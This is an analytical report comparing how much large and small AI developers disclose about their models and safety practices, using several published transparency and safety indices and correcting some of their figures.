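Research on corporate social responsibility offers a more precise reason to distrust what large companies publish. In *Walking and Talking Corporate Social Responsibility*, Wickert, Scherer and Spence (2016) distinguish between "talk", such as reports and public commitments, and "walk", changes to how the company works. They argue that talk costs large firms relatively little and walk costs them relatively more, while the reverse is true for small firms. Large firms therefore tend to promise more than they implement, and small firms tend to do more than they report.

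The argument is that a larger firm can report on its work more easily but has more trouble changing it. A large firm already has people who write reports, and one report can cover the whole company. But changing daily work means coordinating many teams. If every pair of teams had to agree on a new procedure, a company with 5 teams would need 10 agreements and a company with 50 teams would need 1,225. In practice, managers make most of these agreements unnecessary, but coordination still gets harder with size. In a small firm, the owner can often just tell everyone what to do, but a formal report might take up much of one employee's year.

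The theory predicts that AI developers with more staff will publish more safety frameworks and longer system cards but keep a smaller share of their commitments, and that this gap will widen as a developer grows. Anthropic would be a good test because it has grown quickly. If the theory is right, an index that counts published documents will overrate large developers and underrate small ones.

However, the theory probably fits some safety work much better than the rest. Getting every team to wait for test results before using a new model is a coordination problem, which a small developer should find easier. But testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon requires specialists and money, which a small developer may not have. The theory also does not easily explain why Amazon came last for transparency in 2023 despite its size. Disclosing information about its model may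 have been easy for Amazon, but the company evidently did not want to do so.

The evidence for the theory is limited. Wickert and his co-authors developed a conceptual model but did not test it on data. An earlier qualitative study of Swiss companies, *Organizing Corporate Social Responsibility in Small and Large Firms* (Wickert, 2013), found that the smaller ones were not necessarily less advanced in putting responsibility into practice. That finding is consistent with the theory, but neither the model nor the study concerns AI.

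### Four disputed questions

The two sides disagree on four questions, and evidence can help with all of them:

- Do larger developers disclose more? Those who favour size expect so. The weak version predicts no relationship, and the strong version predicts that larger developers disclose less, especially about training data and methods. The answer may depend on whether size means staff, revenue or market value.
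- Does money become safety work that outsiders can check? A rich developer can pay for more research and testing, but critics expect it to keep control of the results. Spending figures alone cannot settle this.
- Does scrutiny change what developers do? Anthropic's reversal shows that it can. The disagreement is over how often this happens, and whether developers give up anything that matters to their business.
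- Should legal duties depend on size? If safety work has high fixed costs and the most dangerous models come from a few large developers, it makes sense to put the heaviest duties on them. Someone who accepts the weak version might base duties on a model's abilities instead. Believers in the strong version have the most reason to want strict rules for large developers, and also the most reason to fear that those developers will write them.

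## Whether larger developers disclose more about their models

The main evidence on this question comes from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and several other universities have published three times since 2023. The 2025 edition scores 13 companies, and the larger ones disclose slightly more on average, but only because of IBM. The customers a developer chooses to serve predict its score much better than its size does.

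### How the index works

In April 2025, Wan and colleagues asked 23 companies to report on their flagship models by answering each of the index's 100 yes-or-no indicators. Seven agreed, and the researchers wrote reports for six others they thought too important to leave out, using an AI agent to help search public documents. Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. The team then sent each company its provisional score, and many replied with corrections or extra information, which raised the average score by almost 10 points.

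The table gives the final scores. Staff numbers for the five publicly traded companies come from their accounts, and Google's figure covers its whole parent company. The other eight were private in 2025 and most published no headcount, so the table gives only their rough size. Mistral is a French developer, and xAI is Elon Musk's AI company.

| Developer | Score | Staff around mid-2025 | Sells models to | Weights | Who wrote the report |
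|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | about 270,000 | Businesses | Open | Company |
| Writer | 72 | hundreds | Businesses | Closed | Company |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | hundreds | Businesses | Open | Company |
| Anthropic | 46 | a thousand or more | Both | Closed | Researchers |
| Google | 41 | about 187,000 | Both | Closed | Company |
| Amazon | 39 | about 1.5 million | Businesses | Closed | Company |
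| OpenAI | 35 | a thousand or more | Both | Closed | Company |
| DeepSeek | 32 | hundreds | Both | Open | Researchers |
| Meta | 31 | about 76,000 | Consumers | Open | Company |
| Alibaba | 26 | about 124,000 | Both | Open | Researchers |
| Mistral | 18 | hundreds | Both | Closed | Researchers |
| Midjourney | 14 | hundreds | Consumers | Closed | Researchers |
| xAI | 14 | a thousand or more | Both | Closed | Researchers |

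The average score is 40.7. These scores cover the companies' flagship models as of May 2025, before most of Anthropic's recent growth. They also count disclosures regardless of how informative they are. In 2024, AI21 Labs gave exact numbers for the two kinds of chip it had used to train its model. In 2025, it gave only a rough total of 1,500 processors for its new model, but the less precise figure did not affect its score.

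### Established firms and startups

Wan and colleagues reported average scores of 46.4 for six established technology firms and 35.6 for seven startups, but these averages do not match their lists of companies. They count xAI as an established firm because it now includes the social network X. With xAI in that group, the final scores average 41.0 for established firms and 40.4 for startups, so the established firms have almost no advantage. The reported 46.4 is correct only if xAI is counted as a startup.

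| Calculation | Established firms | Startups |
|---|---|---|
| As printed | 46.4 | 35.6 |
| Final scores, xAI counted as established | 41.0 (6 companies) | 40.4 (7 companies) |
| Final scores, xAI counted as a startup | 46.4 (5 companies) | 37.1 (8 companies) |
| The same, without IBM | 34.3 (4 companies) | 37.1 (8 companies) |

The researchers probably did treat xAI as a startup when they calculated these averages. The medians they printed, 39 and 33.5, also match the final scores only if xAI counts as a startup, and they described all the established firms as publicly traded, which xAI was not. Even then, the startup average is 1.5 points too low, probably because the paper mixes provisional and final scores, since it gives Anthropic 43 points in one passage and 46 in another.

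Counting xAI as a startup gives the more favourable result for larger developers, but it is still weak evidence that size helps. Established firms lead by 9 points, and the standard error of that difference is about 15 points, so a gap this large could easily arise by chance. If IBM is excluded, the startups lead.

The paper's comparison of disclosure about computing power has a similar problem. Without the indicator for who supplied the computing power, established firms disclosed 18.8% of the information the researchers looked for, and startups disclosed 21.4%. These percentages are right only if xAI counts as an established firm, so the paper seems to have classified it in two different ways. Each figure also depends heavily on one company. IBM earned eight of the established firms' nine points, and Writer earned eight of the startups' twelve.

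All these figures come from the paper's December 2025 version. Wan and colleagues published the paper in the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026.

### Ranking the companies by staff

Dividing companies into two groups discards a lot of information, since it treats Meta and Amazon as the same size. A rank correlation uses more of it. Spearman's version ranks the companies once by size and once by score, takes the difference *d* between each company's two ranks, and combines the differences:

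ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / n(n² − 1)

Here *n* is the number of companies. The result is 1 if the two rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. Amazon, for example, ranks first by staff and sixth by score, so its *d* is 5 and it adds 25 to the sum.

The five publicly traded companies have the most staff, in the order Amazon, IBM, Google, Alibaba and Meta. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI come next, followed by the five developers with only hundreds of employees. The order within each of these last two groups is uncertain, which leaves 720 possible rankings. Across these rankings, the correlation between staff and score ranges from about zero to 0.41, with an average of 0.20. With 13 companies, a correlation must exceed about 0.56 to be significant at the 5% level, so none of these is statistically significant. Leaving out IBM lowers the average to 0.02.

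Size may still matter. The average correlation of 0.20 is not far from the correlation of about 0.28 implied by Pham's review of ordinary companies. But a study would need around a hundred developers to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.28, and there may not be that many worth scoring.

If size means training compute, larger developers may instead disclose less. Wan and colleagues note that developers reveal the least about compute for the models thought to have used the most. Only IBM and Writer disclosed what their models cost to build, and both amounts were small, at about 10 million dollars for IBM's and 7 to 8 million for Writer's. IBM is therefore a very large company that scored well with a fairly small model. The model's size may partly explain IBM's openness, because a model that cost 10 million dollars probably contains fewer secrets that a leading competitor would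 want. But having a small model is clearly not enough to make a developer transparent, since Midjourney scored only 14.

An earlier study, *AI Data Transparency* (Worth, Snaith and colleagues, 2024), gives slight support to the opposite view. It examined 25 models involved in reported AI incidents and looked for ten kinds of information about their training data. On average, developers disclosed two of the ten for each model. Most of the models with any disclosure came from big technology companies, and the researchers wondered whether smaller companies disclose even less. They said they had too little evidence to conclude this, since most incidents in the database they used involve big technology companies.

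The missing companies could also bias the comparison. Wan and colleagues name nine companies that they contacted but did not score. Adobe, Apple, Baidu, Microsoft and Nvidia declined to take part, as did two startups, 01.AI and Cohere, while Stability AI and Zhipu AI never replied. Including these nine, four of ten large companies and three of twelve startups wrote their own reports. One company that declined said its team was too busy, a problem that a larger staff should solve, but Apple and Microsoft surely had enough staff to take part. If all nine had scored 25, the average for companies that did not write their own reports, the large companies would average 35.7 and the startups 33.1.

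### What large and small developers disclose

Companies differ in the kind of information they publish, which total scores do not show. Wan and colleagues observe that smaller companies tend to be more willing to explain how they build their models, while members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body, put their greater resources into writing policies. The index includes five Forum members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI). The table compares their published scores with those of the five developers that have the fewest staff (AI21 Labs, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and Writer).

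| Subject | Indicators | Average points, Forum members | Average points, five smallest developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring training data; compute | 21 | 3.6 | 7.0 |
| Model risks and safeguards | 10 | 4.6 | 2.6 |
| Rules for behaviour and use; safeguards after release | 14 | 11.6 | 8.6 |
| Monitoring after release | 7 | 3.6 | 2.8 |
| Amount of use; users and impact | 12 | 2.2 | 4.2 |

The first row fits the strong version of the case against size, which predicts that larger developers disclose less about training data and methods. But scores vary widely among the smallest developers. Writer got 16 of the 21 points, AI21 Labs 13 and DeepSeek 6, while Midjourney and Mistral got none. A small developer seems able to be open about these things, but not likely to be. IBM got all 21 points, so a large developer can be open about them too.

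The companies' explanations suggest that commercial secrecy is a major reason they withhold information. Anthropic said the information was proprietary for 27 of the 100 indicators. Google acknowledged that it did not publish the information for 30 indicators and sometimes gave a more specific reason. It argued that publishing its training compute alongside details of the model's design and data could help competitors work out its methods and might also help attackers. Small developers could make the same arguments, but a company with the best model has more that competitors would want to copy.

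Forum members disclose more than other companies when the information takes the form of a policy. This roughly fits Wickert et al.'s theory of talk and practice, since big companies already employ people to write such documents. Members also disclose slightly more about how they monitor their models after release, but less about how much people use the models and with what effects. None of the 13 companies published detailed usage figures for its flagship model, although Anthropic published an analysis of a million consumer conversations.

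The last row of the table probably makes the small developers look more transparent than they are. In 2025 the researchers began giving points to companies that said they lacked some information and named whoever had it. A developer that sells to other businesses can often truthfully say that its customers hold the usage data. Writer got all five points for usage data, even though it told the researchers that it lacked key information about how its customers used its models.

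The Forum's members also have similar totals, from 31 to 46. Anthropic and OpenAI got the same result on 85 of the 100 indicators, and Anthropic earned all but two of the points that OpenAI did. Wan and colleagues found no evidence that the Forum coordinates what its members disclose. They suggest that major companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from an outstanding one.

If that is right, public attention raises the lowest scores but has little effect on the others. The visibility argument would then be partly right, because the public could count on a well-known company to disclose at least a minimum of information. The scores are consistent with this, since all three companies that scored below 20 were private and no publicly traded company scored below 26. But even if private companies were no more likely to score badly, the three lowest scorers would all be private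 by chance about one time in five.

### Customers, open weights and effort

The four developers that sell their models mainly to businesses averaged 68 points, compared with 30 for the seven that sell to both businesses and consumers and 22.5 for the two that focus on consumers. The researchers counted a developer as selling mainly to businesses if it had its own paid API but no app in Google's app store, which is why Amazon is in this group despite its large retail business.

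This gap is much harder to attribute to chance than the one between established firms and startups. There are 715 ways to choose four companies out of 13, and only three of them give a total as high as the business-focused group's. Wan and colleagues divided the companies in several ways, so at least one division was likely to show a large gap by chance, but that is probably not enough to explain a result this strong.

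A plausible reason is that a bank that builds a service on someone else's model takes on some of the model's risks, so it may want to know where the training data came from and how the developer tested the model. A person choosing a chatbot is less likely to ask. IBM advertises its models partly on trust and points out that some others were trained on pirated data. However, not every developer sees the incentive in the same way. One company declined to take part in the index on the grounds that this type of transparency is not appropriate for enterprise-focused companies, and Amazon's score of 39 points suggests that it feels the incentive less strongly than IBM does.

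Among these four companies, the larger ones do not disclose more once customers are taken into account. The two large companies, IBM and Amazon, average 67 points, and the two small ones, Writer and AI21 Labs, average 69.

Open weights explain much less. The five developers that release the weights of their flagship models average 50 points, and the eight that keep them closed average 35. IBM again accounts for most of the gap, and without it the open group's average drops to 39. The median score is higher for closed developers (37) than for open ones (32). Open developers still disclose more on particular subjects. Four of the five disclosed the size of their training data, while Writer was the only closed developer to do so.

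The third explanation is effort. Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, while those whose reports the researchers wrote averaged 25. Part of this gap comes from the method, because a company can publish new information in its report, such as a chart of how its AI teams are organised, and the researchers cannot. On 59% of the upstream indicators, only companies that had written their own reports scored. AI21 Labs gained 19 points just by responding to its provisional score. IBM copied the format of the researchers' sample answers almost throughout, so some of its 95 points may reflect skill at filling in this form.

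The companies that wrote reports also seem to be more open in general. Wan and colleagues checked this with six indicators that require public evidence, such as whether anyone can download the model's weights. The companies that wrote reports scored 4.6 out of 6 on these indicators, and the others scored 3.5. The difference is smaller than on the whole index but still noticeable.

All four business-focused developers wrote their own reports, but this doesn't seem to explain their high scores. Google, Meta and OpenAI also wrote their own and averaged only 36 points, 32 fewer than the business-focused developers. Among developers that do not focus on businesses, those three scored about 11 points more than the six that left the reports to the researchers. These comparisons involve very few companies, but they suggest that a developer's type of customer affects its score more than whether it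 writes its own report.

The index is not fully independent of the companies. The Stanford centre that houses it partners with several of them, including IBM and Google, and one of the lead researchers took a job at Google in October 2025. Wan and colleagues disclose these ties and say they did not affect the results. The scores were final before the researcher moved, and Google's score of 41 points does not look like favouritism.

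### Changes since 2023

Wan and colleagues conclude that transparency depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it. They accept that lawsuits over copyright and competition over computing power discourage every developer from disclosing upstream information. But those pressures cannot explain why IBM got all 34 upstream points while Midjourney and Mistral got none.

This argument is limited because "choice" here means whatever the known pressures don't explain, and some of that may be due to pressures nobody has measured. IBM's customers, for example, may demand more disclosure than OpenAI's do. A better test is whether a company's disclosure changes sharply while its size and customers stay roughly the same.

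Meta is the clearest case of a developer's disclosure changing while it remained a giant company. It had the highest score in 2023, with 54 points, and rose to 60 in 2024 before falling to 31 in 2025. Stanford HAI notes that Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, its flagship model in the 2025 edition. For an earlier model, Meta had described which behaviours it permitted and prohibited, how it instructed the people who created training data, and the stages of training. It disclosed none of this for Llama 4, and it named the type of chip it had used but no longer said how many.

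OpenAI's score went from 48 in 2023 to 49 in 2024, then fell to 35 in 2025. The company stopped naming Microsoft as the supplier of its computing power. In the GPT-4 system card, it had also explained how human reviewers and automated systems enforced its rules for users, with penalties ranging from warnings to bans. The card for o3, the model scored in 2025, contains far less detail about enforcement.

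OpenAI's score declined while the company was growing quickly, but this is weak evidence that growth makes developers more secretive. Anthropic was also growing quickly, and its score rose from 36 in 2023 to 51 in 2024 and was still 46 in 2025.

Mistral had the largest fall, from 55 points in 2024 to 18 in 2025, and lost all 15 of its upstream points. In 2024 the researchers scored a model whose weights anyone could download, but by 2025 the company's flagship model was closed. Mistral had also stopped writing its own report. Its managers made these decisions, but the decisions look like part of a change in business strategy, which makes it hard to separate choice from incentive.

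AI21 Labs, by contrast, raised its score from 25 in 2023 to more than double that in 2024, before slipping by less than ten points to 66. A change in method helped. Companies could submit reports containing new information for the first time in 2024, and about half of AI21's points that year came from such information. But every company scored in 2024 had the same opportunity, and the average one used it for about 17 indicators. AI21, a small developer, made more use of it than most, which counts against the view that disclosure requires great resources.

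The scores from different years are not fully comparable. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same in 2025, while 55 were new and the rest were adapted, often to make them stricter. The 2025 edition also added four companies, which averaged only 21.5 points, and dropped several others. These changes affect how well the scores support the claim that the whole industry has become more secretive. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) repeats that transparency declined in 2025, and the average score did fall from 58 to 41. But the nine companies in both editions fell by only five or six points on average, and stricter indicators could account for some or all of that.

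The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Bommasani and colleagues.

Stricter indicators cannot explain the differences between companies, though. Under the same new indicators, IBM gained 31 points and Meta lost 29, although both are very large companies and had been only four points apart the year before. Among the smaller developers, Writer gained 16 points while Mistral lost 37. Whether leaders' preferences or changes in the business caused them, such large shifts in opposite directions are good evidence that a company's size does not determine its openness.

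### Non-profit and academic developers

The index covers only companies, on the grounds that non-profit and academic developers behave differently. This excludes some of the most open developers, most of which are small by commercial standards.

The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, publishes the weights of its OLMo language models together with their training data and the code for training and testing them. Two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, took a similar approach with Apertus, which they released with Switzerland's national supercomputing centre in September 2025. Of the 13 companies in the index, only IBM gave outsiders access to its training data or released code that would let them train the model.

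These developers have less reason to keep secrets because they are not competing to sell access to a better model. Publishing is also part of their purpose, since other scientists need to know how a model was made to build on it properly. Not all developers this open are tiny organisations. The developers of Apertus had the use of a public supercomputer and the support of two large universities.

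The 2023 edition of the index gives some indication of how such a developer would score, because one of its ten models was BLOOMZ, from the open collaboration BigScience. BLOOMZ's scores, which Worth and colleagues reprint, varied widely by subject. It got 86% of the points for describing the human labour behind its data, compared with an average of 17%, and 60% for the data itself, compared with an average of 20%, but none for risks or safeguards. Academic developers may explain very well how they built a model but say little about its dangers, perhaps because they lack the staff to test for them.

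*Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) notes that fully open projects such as the Allen Institute's typically get less visibility and use than large corporate models. This weakens the argument that visibility leads to transparency, since some of the most transparent developers are among the least visible. Low use also limits what their openness can achieve, because the public needs information more about the models it uses.

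The label "open" is a poor guide to how much a developer discloses about a model. The European Open Source AI Index, run by researchers at Radboud University, grades models on 14 aspects of openness, including their data, code and documentation. It has placed OLMo close to the top and Meta's Llama models far below. Two of the researchers behind it, Andreas Liesenfeld and Mark Dingemanse, accuse companies of "open-washing", or promoting models as open source to gain users and a good reputation without meeting the usual standards. Meta's Llama 2 is a well-known example. Its weights were available to download, but the head of the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, said it did not qualify. *Why Companies "Democratise" Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes concerns about open-washing by "startups and industry giants alike".

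## Whether larger developers report more on safety and risk

Size appears to help more with reporting on safety than with explaining how a model was built. But the companies that report most on safety are mainly those training the most advanced models, and these are not always the biggest. Anthropic, which had fewer than a thousand employees at the time, came second in a study of companies' promises to the White House, and Apple came last.

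### Promises to the White House

In 2023 the White House persuaded 15 companies to make eight voluntary commitments on AI, and Apple joined them in July 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting model weights from theft, and publishing reports on what the models can do and where they fail, but no one was responsible for checking whether the companies followed through.

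Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest. The disagreements arose partly because some commitments, such as protecting children, are very vague.

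The average score was 53%. The table also gives each company's rank by market value in December 2025, from the list that Saeri and colleagues used.

| Company | Score | Signed | Frontier Model Forum | Rank by market value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | July 2023 | Member | Private |
| Anthropic | 80% | July 2023 | Member | Private |
| Google | 77% | July 2023 | Member | 3 |
| Microsoft | 73% | July 2023 | Member | 4 |
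| Amazon | 67% | July 2023 | Member | 5 |
| Meta | 67% | July 2023 | Member | 7 |
| IBM | 53% | September 2023 | – | 43 |
| Nvidia | 50% | September 2023 | – | 1 |
| Salesforce | 50% | September 2023 | – | 63 |
| Palantir | 47% | September 2023 | – | 22 |
| Cohere | 43% | September 2023 | – | Private |
| Scale AI | 40% | September 2023 | – | Private |
| Adobe | 37% | September 2023 | – | Below 100 |
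| Inflection | 37% | July 2023 | – | Private |
| Stability AI | 37% | September 2023 | – | Private |
| Apple | 13% | July 2024 | – | 2 |

These scores come from the paper's full table of indicators. The paper's text lists Palantir and Scale AI at 37% each, which is inconsistent with the averages it reports.

The scores are mixed evidence on whether size helps. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, averaging 74% compared with 41% for the other ten companies, and four of the six are among the world's seven most valuable listed companies. However, the ten publicly traded companies and the six private ones have the same average.

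| | Publicly traded | Private |
|---|---|---|
| Forum members | 71% (4 companies) | 82% (2 companies) |
| Other signatories | 42% (6 companies) | 39% (4 companies) |
| All | 53% (10 companies) | 53% (6 companies) |

Among the ten publicly traded companies, the rank correlation between market value and score is 0.22. With a sample that small, it would have to reach about 0.65 to be statistically significant. Excluding Apple raises the correlation to 0.62, which is still not significant.

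Larger developers compare better when size is measured by training compute. OpenAI and Anthropic used far more compute than the other four private companies and scored about twice as high. The Forum's members were also roughly the leading US developers of advanced models. Nvidia and Apple, which averaged 32%, are worth more than any Forum member, but their own models were much less prominent.

Apple's score is a little unfair, because the study ended only five months after Apple signed, while the other companies had at least 15 months. Apple also got none of the four points for marking images and sound as AI-generated. Fourteen companies got all four, in many cases because they made no models that produce either. But even with those four points, Apple would have scored 27% and come last.

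The effects of early signing and Forum membership are hard to separate. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 45%. Two extra months probably made little difference, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments already suited the first group's businesses better. Six of the seven July signers were Forum members by the time of the study. The seventh, Inflection, scored only 37%, but this is weak evidence that signing early was not enough, because Microsoft had hired most of Inflection's staff in March 2024.

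Forum membership also earned points directly, since one indicator measured whether a company belonged to a body that shares information about risks. Without that indicator, the gap between members and other companies shrinks only slightly, from 34 percentage points to 32.

A more serious problem is that the commitments suited some companies much better than others. The July version applied only to models more powerful than GPT-4, Claude 2 and any others then available. In September, the White House broadened this to cover models more powerful than each company's own best. Even so, Wang and colleagues point out that some commitments made little sense for signatories that mostly do not develop models. Such a company might score badly without having broken any commitment relevant to its work.

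The scores also measure what companies published, which may differ from what they did. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting. Most companies got no points for protecting model weights, but some may have had good security that they preferred not to describe. (The paper gives the number with no points as 11 in its text and 10 in its table, because the two disagree about Palantir.)

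Some companies outside the Forum did well on the commitment to public reporting, the only one that was explicitly about telling the public something. IBM and Nvidia got six of the seven points, as many as Amazon and Google. Cohere, a Canadian startup with a few hundred employees, got five, as many as OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, which are much larger.

The difference is larger for safety testing. The researchers found published safety evaluations from five of the six Forum members, all except Microsoft, and from none of the other ten companies. Limited capacity could explain the lack of published evaluations from a startup such as Cohere or Stability AI, but not from Nvidia, Apple or IBM.

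### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, publishes a report card on leading developers twice a year. For the July 2026 edition, *AI Safety Index* (2026), its staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June and organised it into 37 indicators in six domains, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing. Seven outside experts then graded the companies, and the Institute averaged the grades on a scale where an A is worth 4.0, a C 2.0 and an F 0.

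The table uses the most recent staff numbers given earlier, where available. The numbers for Google and Alibaba cover the whole parent company, though the Index grades only Google DeepMind and Alibaba Cloud.

| Company | Staff | Overall score | Information sharing | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5,300 | 2.66 | B+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | about 4,500 | 2.28 | B− | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | about 187,000 | 2.01 | B− | Yes |
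| Meta | about 76,000 | 1.32 | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | hundreds | 0.88 | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | about 124,000 | 0.87 | D | No |
| xAI | a thousand or more | 0.65 | D | No |
| DeepSeek | a few hundred | 0.47 | D− | No |
| Mistral | hundreds | 0.33 | D− | No |

Larger companies score somewhat higher. The order by number of staff is uncertain among Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, and among the three smallest companies, so there are 36 possible rankings. Across these, the correlation between staff and overall score ranges from 0.30 to 0.63 and averages 0.47. That is more than twice the average correlation for the Foundation Model Transparency Index, but with nine companies it would have to reach 0.70 to be statistically significant.

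The three giants, Google, Meta and Alibaba, average 1.40, and the six specialist developers average 1.21. The difference is small, but the specialists' scores vary widely and include both the two highest and the three lowest overall.

Alibaba and Z.ai make the best matched pair. Both are Chinese, so they work under the same laws, but Alibaba has more than a hundred times as many staff. Their overall scores are almost identical. They have the same grade in five of the six domains, and Alibaba is slightly ahead on governance. Neither has published a safety framework, although Z.ai promised one at an AI summit in Seoul in 2024. The reviewers considered Z.ai more transparent than its Chinese peers, though.

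These two companies are harder to compare with American ones because Chinese law requires them to remove unlawful AI-generated content and report it to the authorities. They are therefore partly accountable to the state, through reports the public may never see.

Anthropic and Meta differ much more, and in the opposite direction from what the capacity argument predicts. Meta has about 14 times as many staff and far more revenue, but scored only half as high. Anthropic publishes the standing instructions it gives its chatbot and a detailed description of how it wants its models to behave. Meta publishes neither, though it has promised the description. Meta also declined to sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and has not filed a report under the Hiroshima AI Process, a voluntary scheme in which the OECD publishes developers' answers to questions about safety.

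Meta can afford to do these things, so the difference looks like a matter of choice. Its recent rise from sixth place to fourth supports this, since the reviewers noticed that its attitude to the risks of advanced AI had shifted after a change of leadership.

Neither the three largest companies nor the three smallest publish their chatbots' standing instructions or a full description of intended behaviour. Three companies in the middle of the table by number of staff publish at least some of this material. Anthropic publishes both, OpenAI publishes the description, and xAI publishes some of the instructions. xAI began releasing them after unauthorised changes had made its chatbot give politically biased and racially charged answers.

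Whether a company has published a safety framework is more closely related to its size. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI have each published one. The four companies that haven't are the three smallest and Alibaba. This also fits the theory of Wickert and his co-authors that larger firms find it easier to produce documents, especially since the reviewers complained that the published frameworks often lack measurable thresholds and independent audits, and that several companies had weakened earlier promises to pause.

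#### How far to trust the grades

Each reviewer chose how to weight the indicators within a domain, and not every reviewer graded every domain. The Institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how much the reviewers disagreed or recalculate the scores with different weights. The gap of 0.01 between Z.ai and Alibaba is too small to mean anything, but the gap of 1.34 between Anthropic and Meta is probably meaningful.

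The information-sharing grade also covers much more than information sharing. Only two of its ten indicators concern documents about how a company wants its models to behave. Others concern the voluntary codes the company has signed, its position on proposed laws, and how often its leaders warn about catastrophe.

That last indicator counts against Mistral. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, calls warnings about extreme risks a distraction and believes some large companies exaggerate them to win regulations that would shut out smaller competitors. Mensch may be wrong, but he is open about what he thinks. A better reason for a low grade is that Mistral has no safety framework, though it too promised one in Seoul.

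Two other indicators concern the Institute's own projects. One gives companies credit for answering its survey, and the other gives them credit for agreeing with the Institute by endorsing an October 2025 statement that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. Z.ai's chief executive signed the statement, and no other company's leaders did.

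Some reviewers also hold strong views. Sneha Revanur runs an organisation that campaigns for AI regulation. David Krueger, a machine learning researcher, called the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous" in a comment that the Future of Life Institute published alongside the grades. The Institute says it chose reviewers for their expertise and for having no conflicts of interest. A panel less worried about extreme risks might have ranked the companies differently, although the reviewers' opinions don't make the grades wrong.

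The survey probably affects the scores more than its status as a single indicator suggests. The five companies that answered it took the top five places, which would happen by chance one time in 126. Companies that are already open may be more willing to answer, but answers can also raise scores by giving reviewers information missing from the public record, such as how a company protects whistleblowers. xAI answered the survey for previous editions but not for this one, and fell from fourth place to seventh, though reviewers also had many other criticisms of it.

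Z.ai answered the survey's 35 questions and Alibaba did not, even though Alibaba has more staff and should have found it easier. This is another case where willingness seems to matter more than resources.

### The world's largest listed companies

Saeri and colleagues' survey of listed companies has the largest sample and shows the clearest difference by size. Of the 100 largest companies by market value, 32% acknowledged no AI risk. The estimate for the 1,000 largest was 62%, which works out to about 65% of those ranked from 101 to 1,000. Given the researchers' margin of error, the 65% could be anywhere from 56% to 74%, so chance is very unlikely to explain the gap.

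A large company might acknowledge more risks simply because it publishes more. The researchers gave a company credit if any of its documents acknowledged a risk, so a company with a long annual report, a sustainability report and a page on AI ethics had more chances to earn credit than one with only an annual report.

The bigger limitation is that the study mostly covers companies that use AI. Of the 200 companies in the sample, 186 used AI in their work or products, while only 15 developed general-purpose models. The researchers considered this the main AI role of just four of those 15 (Google's parent Alphabet, Meta, Alibaba and Baidu). The rest of the sample includes banks, oil companies and supermarkets. A bank may warn investors that criminals could use AI to defraud its customers, for example, but that warning doesn't include any information about how the model was tested.

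The thirteen general-purpose developers in the top 100 acknowledged more risks than other companies, but left out some of the most serious. The table compares their statements with 272 experts' ratings of how responsible such developers are for addressing each risk, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Risk | Developers that acknowledged it (of 13) | Responsibility, as rated by experts |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 11 | 4.6 |
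| Loss of privacy | 9 | 4.6 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 8 | 4.8 |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 4 | 4.9 |
| AI that acts against human goals | 2 | 4.9 |
| Harmful interactions between AI systems | 1 | 4.7 |
| Racing to release AI at the expense of safety | 0 | 4.8 |
| Concentration of power | 0 | 4.2 |

The experts thought developers had the greatest responsibility for dangerous capabilities and for AI that acts against human goals, but few developers mentioned either. The last two rows matter most to the argument about size because critics of large developers worry particularly about racing and concentrated power. None of the top 100 companies acknowledged either risk. The experts estimated that each had around a 50% chance of causing severe or catastrophic harm by 2030 if companies and governments take no new precautions.

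These numbers probably understate how much some developers report. The researchers left out system cards, where developers usually discuss dangerous capabilities and misaligned behaviour. They also left out unlisted developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Anthropic's prospectus, whose first risk factor is misaligned behaviour by its models, appeared months after they finished collecting documents. Including system cards would probably make less difference for racing and concentrated power, since a document about a single model rarely discusses the structure of the industry.

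The sample has too few smaller developers to compare with these 13. It also shows little about how companies respond to the risks. Of the 100 largest companies, 71 described at least one precaution, but they rarely explained which risk it was for.

### Why size helps more here than with disclosure about models

Eight companies appear in both the AI Safety Index and the Transparency Index, so the two can be compared on the same sample. For these eight, the average correlation between number of staff and score is 0.49 for safety and 0.23 for transparency, and neither is statistically significant. More than half of the difference comes from DeepSeek, which ranks fourth of the eight for transparency about its models but seventh for safety. IBM similarly came first in the Transparency Index but scored lower on its White House commitments than all six Forum members.

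Secrecy is probably part of the explanation. A policy on when to delay a release reveals few secrets, unlike a description of training data and methods, so even a large developer with valuable models can publish a great deal about safety while keeping quiet about its data.

Reporting on risks can also take more than consulting existing records. DeepSeek can use its own records to describe how it trained a model, but it would have to run new tests to report on many of the model's dangers. BigScience's BLOOMZ model likewise had good scores for data and none for risks or safeguards.

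Finally, people who assess safety reporting tend to ask about the dangers of the most powerful models. A company that trains a small model has fewer of these dangers to test for, but it usually gets no credit for that. This would make developers with a lot of training compute look better even if they were no more willing to disclose information.

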